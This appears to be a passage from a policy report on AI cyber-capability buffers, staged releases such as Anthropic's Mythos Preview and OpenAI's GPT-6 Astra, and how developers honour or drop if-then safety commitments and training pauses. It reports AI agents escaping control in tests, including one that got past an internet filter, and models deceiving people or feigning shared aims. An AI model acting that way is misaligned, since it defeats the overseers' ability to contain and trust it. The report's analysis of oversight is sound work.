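Reaching 95% would take 13 months even at the example's steady rate, which is optimistic because the last hospitals are likely to be the slowest, with old equipment or no technical staff. Security teams often have to test a fix to make sure it won't crash their systems, and many fixes require downtime, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). That downtime is hard to schedule for a hospital's patient records.

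The example also leaves out that a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. When Anthropic had Mythos Preview study 18 recent Firefox security fixes, the model built working attacks from eight of them. In October, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had done something similar for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. It used fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but they show that a skill that drew attention in Mythos Preview had at least partly reached an open-weight model within seven months.

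A fix protects only the people who have installed it. A government that wants to know how well it used the buffer before a capability spread should therefore count the systems that have been fixed, though this is much harder than counting published fixes.

### What defenders did with early access

The best evidence on how defenders use the time before a capability spreads comes from Anthropic's model Mythos Preview. When Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, it said that the ability to find software flaws would spread before long. Through Project Glasswing, it gave launch partners and more than 40 other organisations early access so they could look for flaws in important software before attackers did.

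*Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners had identified more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. Partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found about 5,500 more by October. Over 33,000 of the total were of high or critical severity, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic believes the true number is at least five times higher, because the partners' figures come from a limited survey.

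Repairs went much more slowly. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 patches by October, about 7% of the flaws. Even if every patch had fixed a serious flaw, only 28% of the serious flaws would have been fixed. In the hospital example, 37% of the repairs would be finished within two months.

Anthropic's public ledger shows even fewer fixes. In November, the security firm VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings in it, of which 7,349 were public and only 217 had a recorded fix. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. The 217 is hard to compare with the 9,300, because the 217 comes from a public list and the 9,300 includes a survey of 33 organisations. VulnCheck had also warned in September that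 Anthropic updated the ledger rarely and in bulk, so some recent fixes may be missing. Both counts still suggest that defenders spent most of the buffer learning what was broken.

In May Anthropic wrote that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws now limited progress more than finding them did. The volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source software were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed time to design fixes. Reports can also be wrong or unimportant. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, by VulnCheck's count. In June Anthropic said it would shift its support towards disclosing and fixing flaws and getting the fixed software into use.

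The security expert Bruce Schneier is more suspicious. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he calls the programme "a fantastic PR move", denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws, and objects that Anthropic withholds the details outsiders need to check its claims. Chauvin, Barry and colleagues (2026) at Epoch AI conclude that the improvement in building attacks was real and large, but that the gain in finding flaws is unclear because organisations also spent far more on looking. If they are right, organisations would have found some of those flaws without Mythos Preview by spending the same amount.

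VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it could trace to Anthropic. This might be because the early warning worked or because most of the flaws were never attractive to criminals, and the count alone doesn't show which.

Given these results, a government preparing for the time before the next dangerous capability spreads would probably gain more from paying people to check reported flaws and write and install fixes than from giving another fifty organisations a tool that finds more flaws. It could sign contracts for this work before the next model exists.

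In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into a restricted-release programme with three levels of access. Individual researchers and operators of essential services can apply for the defensive level, which covers work such as responding to break-ins. Only organisations can apply for a second level, which covers testing security through authorised attacks. The least restricted level is for a small group that tests systems such as power grids and flight control, and the US government helps vet the group's members.

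OpenAI similarly restricted part of a single product when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The public version refused advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers received the full abilities. OpenAI said it planned to widen access and loosen the restrictions over time. This approach lets ordinary customers write and translate with the new model while defenders use the dangerous features, so it sacrifices fewer benefits than withholding the whole model, as Anthropic did in April. But it also depends more on the refusals, because many more people can try to get around them.

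Open-weight developers can stage a release too, but only once for each model, before they publish the weights. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August but held back the weights while it finished its safety work. Z.ai also offered to use one of its models to scan open-source projects for flaws.

### Whether restriction does more harm than good

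Restriction can slow defenders as well as attackers. When Hugging Face wanted AI help to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents, the American models' safeguards blocked its requests. It instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone could download, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

A serious objection to crude refusals is that they can block defenders, since investigating an attack and preparing one can involve the same questions. Access levels for defenders partly solve this problem, but only for those who apply in time. A hospital that discovers a break-in on a Saturday night can't wait until Monday for an AI company to verify its identity. Companies could vet hospitals, water suppliers and emergency response teams now, and let them switch on the defensive features when they need them.

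Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stopped one attack could stop millions more, which would favour open release. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The Glasswing figures support the critic on this point, because even well-resourced defenders with exclusive access had fixed only a small share of what they found.

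Restriction also gives a lot of power to whoever decides on access. Large technology firms are likely to get a new model first, and a small foreign company may not know whom to ask. If a government takes part in the vetting, it could favour its friends. Lawfare makes a related complaint about improvised government control over releases, where approval might depend as much on good relations with officials as on safety. Published criteria, a deadline for answering applications and an appeal to somebody outside the company would reduce this risk with little added burden.

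These objections grow stronger the longer a restriction lasts. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute notes that controlling nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy, constant spending and even military confrontation. Those controls were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, but AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that as models spread, protecting the systems people rely on matters more than denying adversaries computing power.

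Both arguments are persuasive against permanent restriction but much weaker against a delay of several months. Toner herself supports the current practice of keeping the most advanced models private until open equivalents appear, because even a temporary delay is valuable.

The case for a longer delay is strongest where there is no ready defence, as with a new virus. If a vaccine programme needed two years and the buffer lasted six months, the vaccine would arrive eighteen months too late. Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, expect that restricting access to some capabilities will become increasingly necessary as AI improves. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that removing a model's knowledge of viruses would also hinder students and scientists trying to fight disease.

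How long a restriction should last therefore depends on the defence. Defenders need the same cyber tools as attackers and can begin repairs at once, so it makes sense to restrict those tools briefly and give defenders early access. Most people have no use for detailed help with dangerous viruses, and the defences take years, so a developer could reasonably withhold that help for as long as it remains rare. Somebody would still need to build the vaccines and disease monitoring in the meantime, or the danger would be just as great when the restriction ended.

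Open-weight release is the hardest part to manage, because one company can release a capability that all the others have restricted. The White House's testing framework doesn't cover open models so far, according to The Next Web. A government that wanted to protect the time before a capability spreads would start by asking developers to test models for the most dangerous abilities before publishing their weights. It could ask American companies immediately, but it would have to negotiate with China over the leading recent open models.

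## Making sure a promised response happens

A measure held in reserve works only if somebody acts when its trigger is met. An AI company can set a threshold, find that its model has probably crossed it, and continue without breaking any law. In 2026 Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop, OpenAI had to decide what its threshold required, and both companies paused some training.

### Why people ignore their own triggers

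A ski resort that promises to close its steepest slope whenever the avalanche risk is high may still keep it open. Suppose the owner who made the promise has retired, and one of the resort's two instruments gives a high reading on the busiest weekend of the year. The manager could believe the other instrument, change the definition of "high", or decide that the resort can't afford to lose the weekend's revenue. The manager could also reason that closing the slope might just send skiers to the resort across the valley, which is still open.

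An AI developer has the same five excuses, and its evidence is harder to interpret. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds when explaining why it rewrote its safety policy. Its models pass most quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models exist by the time such studies finish.

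Doubt about a threshold can also stop people cooperating. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha cites experiments based on climate negotiations, in which players had to invest together to avoid a disaster. When they didn't know where the threshold lay, joint investment collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate. An AI company has far more at stake than players in a game, but like them it has to guess what others will do.

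Companies have some reason to keep their triggers vague. A precise trigger exposes the trade-offs a company is making and limits its managers' choices, including their room to bargain with regulators and competitors. Mengesha and colleagues warn that commercial pressure tends to defeat voluntary restraint when nobody verifies or enforces it. Government promises can also fail when staff change. The American testing centre went through several directors in 2026, and a new director may not feel bound by a predecessor's informal promise.

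The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes another way people can miss a trigger: by getting used to the behavior it was meant to catch. It imagines a promise written in 2020 to pause if AI deceived people or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done these things or come close, and development has continued. The example is a little unfair because the conditions were chosen in hindsight and no company had promised to respect them. It is still a good reason to write a trigger down before the behavior starts to look normal.

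### The idea behind if-then commitments

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Holden Karnofsky, Carnegie Endowment, 2024) argues for writing triggers down. Later that year, Karnofsky (2024) gave the standard form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay the model if necessary. For example, a company could promise that if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, it will release the model only with filters that block such help.

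Conditional commitments let people who disagree about when a danger will arrive agree on what to do if it does. In 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had fairly detailed frameworks of this kind, and sixteen companies had announced plans to adopt one. METR later compared twelve published policies and found that nine included conditions for halting release and eight included conditions for halting development.

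A promise like this assumes that the developer will recognise the capability, that suitable safeguards will exist, and that the developer will accept the drawbacks of waiting for them. Anthropic also hoped that its rivals would copy the policy, that crossing a threshold would convince people the danger was real, and that governments would then help with safeguards too hard for one company.

Anthropic says its policy achieved about half of what it was meant to. The policy pushed staff to build better filters, and the company switched on stronger protections in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. But the thresholds produced little agreement about the risks, and governments moved slowly. Anthropic is judging its own policy, but the failures it admits are believable because they are embarrassing to the company.

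### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The table shows the policy's promise to stop in four versions. The first version's wording comes from *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to developers' safety frameworks. The others come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. "ASL-3" is a set of protections against misuse and theft, mainly by criminals and other non-state groups.

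| Version | When Anthropic would stop |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | It would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up |
| 2.2, May 2025 | If a model in training became too capable for its present security, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" |
| 3.0, February 2026 | It would delay a highly capable model that lacked a strong safety case, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
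| 3.4, July 2026 | The same, but it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too |

In Version 3.0, Anthropic also promises to delay if every competitor with a comparable model has strong safety measures and Anthropic has not yet matched those measures. If only one competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to catch up but won't necessarily delay. None of these promises covers the most likely case, in which a close rival has weak safeguards and keeps going.

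The promise to delay while in the lead also has an unstated time limit, because pausing uses up the lead. If Anthropic were four months ahead of a rival moving at the same speed, it could pause for at most four months before the promise expired, or less if a one-month lead didn't count as "significant". A safeguard that takes two years to build would not be ready in time.

This promise may already matter, because it applies to a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one, and METR's November estimate of Anthropic's pace was close to that. But Anthropic would also need clear evidence that no competitor was about to build such a model, which is hard to show while OpenAI is releasing models of similar strength.

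Anthropic argues that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society. If one careful company paused and the others didn't, the least careful ones would set the pace of development, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic gives two other reasons: the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet some of the later requirements alone. It cites the example of a RAND security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND itself said meeting that standard was "currently not possible".

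Those reasons are serious, and the old promise was weaker than it looked. A footnote in version 2.2 of the policy let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, provided Anthropic admitted the overall risk and pressed the US government to act. In his personal post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky expected some people to be upset that the company was no longer "binding ourselves to the mast". He replied that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy.

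Many people had relied on the plain meaning of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the first version as a commitment to pause if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. The newsletter Transformer headlined its February 2026 article "The end of voluntary pauses", and Semafor reported that Anthropic had eased its restrictions to avoid slowing down. Other people can't plan much around a promise that its author can withdraw just before it becomes hard to keep.

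The timing adds to this worry. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote on its policy's history page (2026) that it was getting harder to rule out one threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Two weeks later, version 3.0 left that threshold out. Anthropic had made a similar change in May 2025, the same month it first applied ASL-3, when it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves its ASL-3 security had to stop.

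Neither change proves bad faith. Anthropic gave technical reasons for the 2025 change, and in 2026 it kept publishing reports on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. But a company that can change a rule shortly before it would apply should expect suspicion. Anthropic had also promised in version 2.2 to rehearse incidents, including a pause in training, but the governance commitments in version 3.0 no longer include these exercises.

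The new version has advantages. It requires a public risk report every three to six months, and the board and an outside trust must approve the report if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals are creating the risk anyway. Anthropic has also shown restraint that no threshold required. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that version 3.0 has no cyber threshold, yet Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview six weeks later because of its hacking ability.

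### OpenAI reaches its own Critical threshold

OpenAI, by contrast, had a written cyber rule to apply. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets two levels of cyber capability. A model is "High" if it removes a bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or can invent and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

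The table compares the framework's main requirements with OpenAI's actions in 2026. The account of 7 August comes from Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), and the account of the September events comes from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Axios and AFP.

| What the framework required | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Decide whether a model has reached Critical | Announced on 7 August that it "cannot rule out" this for GPT-6 Astra, and named it Critical on 1 September |
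| Halt further development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards | Paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, and let other work continue |
| Have adequate safeguards before release | Began the rollout on 3 September with the most dangerous cyber features restricted |

OpenAI deserves credit for acting on 7 August, before it was sure. But the 25 days between the warning and the decision matter when a rule applies only after the decision. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy would have treated "cannot rule out" as crossing the threshold. OpenAI stopped only part of the work, and on 28 August, four days before it classified Astra as Critical, it restarted its largest planned training run.

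Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on whether its stricter controls already met a Critical standard on 7 August. If they did, OpenAI could reasonably continue the work that complied with them. If it was still writing that standard, the framework called for a complete halt until the standard was finished. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so the company may have been revising the rules while they applied to it.

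The rollout two days after the designation wasn't necessarily a breach, although it looks rushed. The framework allows release with adequate safeguards, and OpenAI had had almost four weeks to prepare them. The weakness is that OpenAI wrote the threshold, tested the model, approved the safeguards and stood to profit from the release.

### What the two companies paused

In August and September 2026, the two companies also paused some of their training after AI agents got out of control during tests and training. Several of these pauses affected *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success.

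| Announced | Company | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement-learning environments, and cyber evaluations by outsiders | Several weeks, at least for the training |
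| By 25 September | OpenAI | "All other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models | No end date |

The August entries come from Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the September announcement.

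Each company decided for itself when to pause and when to resume. OpenAI promised to end its September pause only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Press reports from late September describe that pause as still in force. On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. That model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

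Being "confident" is a weak condition for restarting because outsiders can't check it. The scope of the September pause is also vague. "Inference with tool-use" could include an agent working for a paying customer, but the press understood the announcement as a pause in training. The trigger is unclear too, because OpenAI's report pointed to an agent that got past an internet filter on 20 September, while the Associated Press connected the pause to earlier incidents involving government websites.

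### Whether a pause is cheap because it is reversible

Two competing companies each stopped valuable work without a government order, and OpenAI restarted its largest run within weeks. These pauses seem to support the claim that temporary measures cost little, but they are weak evidence of what a six-month halt would cost, because companies naturally choose pauses they can afford.

A company that pauses can't recover the lost time, even though it can restart its computers. If OpenAI is progressing as fast as METR found Anthropic to be, a two-week pause gives up about a month of progress at the earlier pace and uses up about a ninth of a four-month lead. Later weeks do more harm than early ones if the company risks losing its lead altogether. If the pause delays a product launch, the company may also lose customers permanently.

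Reversibility also creates the risk that a company will end a pause too early. OpenAI restarted its largest run and 23 days later, on 20 September, had a containment failure, which it gave as the reason for its next pause. This is only weak evidence that the restart was premature, because the agent involved may have come from a different training run. But pressure to restart grows every week, while evidence that the new safeguards work may take months to collect.

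A pause is therefore a minor setback for a company only if it is short, covers a small part of the work, and has a restart test the company can realistically pass. The company can decide in advance what that test is, which runs would stop, and who would check the repairs.

### Making a promise harder to break

No single remedy deals with all five of the ski manager's excuses.

| Remedy | What it prevents | Main cost |
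|---|---|---|
| Automatic trigger | Endless argument about the evidence | Stopping after false alarms |
| Outside verification | A company marking its own test | Delay, and sharing secrets |
| Common thresholds | Pointing to a rival's looser rule | One mistake affects every company |
| Legal force | Dropping the promise when it becomes expensive | A bad rule is hard to correct |
| Expiry date | A restriction that outlasts the danger | It may lapse while the danger remains |
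| Scheduled review | A rule that no longer fits | Staff time and rushed tests |

If a test result automatically triggers a pause, many of the pauses could be false alarms. Suppose, as an invented example, that 5 models in every 100 are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. For every 100 models, it will flag 4.5 dangerous ones and 9.5 safe ones on average, so about two-thirds of pauses will be false alarms. If a second, independent test of the same quality must also flag the model before a pause, false alarms fall to about a fifth of pauses, but the share of dangerous models that get through rises from 10% to 19%. Real tests often share the same blind spots, so a second one would usually help less than this.

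Mengesha warns that false alarms damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it. A fixed trigger can also be set at the wrong level. Anthropic's first policy had a threshold for AI that could copy itself and survive without help. The company later concluded that this level of capability didn't justify ASL-3 safeguards, and decided that reaching it would lead to more testing instead.

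Relying on discretion avoids these mistakes and lets companies respond to dangers that nobody listed, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The small automatic first steps suggested earlier for governments would suit companies too, as long as managers who wanted to do less had to publish their reasons.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only when Anthropic has a highly capable model and has removed important information from its public risk report. Reviewers are asked to comment within 30 days, but they can't stop a release. Since April 2026, the outside trust that Anthropic consults about the policy has also been able to request a review, and it must approve the reviewers.

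Starting a 30-day review at the first serious doubt would avoid much of the delay to a release. OpenAI released Astra two days after naming it Critical, so 30 days may sound slow. But a review that began with the company's warning on 7 August would have ended on 6 September, three days after the rollout began.

Anterola and colleagues propose that all developers share a minimum threshold and a way of measuring it. Any company could set a stricter threshold. At present, a model can be rated High under OpenAI's rule, which is based on what the model can do, without triggering Google DeepMind's rule, which is based on the additional harm the model would cause. OpenAI's Critical level has no equivalent at Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

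For cyber risks, they estimate the yearly harm from each kind of attack as

*E*[*H*] = *N* × *P* × *h*

where *N* is the number of attempts, *P* is the chance that one succeeds and *h* is the harm from each success. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed and each success costs $5 million, for a total of $100 million. If a public model raises this to 1,500 attempts with a 4% success rate, the total becomes $300 million, so the model adds $200 million.

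They then multiply the AI-enabled harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for ordinary public access. If a model would add $200 million in harm under public access, a factor of 0.2 for a small group of trusted users would reduce that to $40 million, and a factor of 1.5 for published weights would raise it to $300 million. A $100 million limit on all three types of release would allow only the one to trusted users.

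This would make decisions like the one on Astra much easier to compare, but the numbers aren't ready to use. Anterola and colleagues chose most of them as illustrations, and their evidence is weakest on how much restricting access reduces harm. They take their rough figure for current cybercrime, $500 billion a year, from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), who give a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They found too little evidence to set a limit for biology. Their threshold for automated AI research is more practical because it depends on the measured rate of AI progress and fits the rules of all three companies.

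California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes and to explain any material change within 30 days. This makes it harder for the developer to quietly ignore a promise, but it can still rewrite one. Anthropic also covers its legal duties in a separate compliance framework, so its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy may not be the document a court would enforce. A law could instead require notice before a change. Ninety days' notice would stop a company from weakening a threshold in the week a model reached it, but would also delay useful corrections unless the law exempted changes that made the rules stricter.

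Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies and government agencies state what they would do in particular scenarios. A company could also back its commitment with a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when its trigger was met. The bond would need to be large, since a company that expects a delay to cost $1 billion would rather forfeit $10 million than delay. An independent party would have to decide whether the trigger had been met.

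An expiry date suits a government restriction because officials have little reason to lift it themselves. A company has reason to end a voluntary pause early, so the pause needs a minimum length and a review before work restarts. For example, OpenAI could have promised in September to wait at least thirty days, then let outside testers try to repeat the escape before it resumed work.

The policy behind the pause also needs regular review. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of them in the first seven months of 2026, so the harder task is to keep companies from using reviews to remove inconvenient rules. Reviewing too often causes problems, too. Anthropic once tested its models every three months, missed a deadline by three days, and extended the interval to six months because its teams were rushing the tests. But progress is now twice as fast, so six months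 brings as much change as a year did then. A sensible schedule would have a fixed date for routine changes and an extra review whenever a company can no longer rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. The old threshold would stay in force until that review ended.
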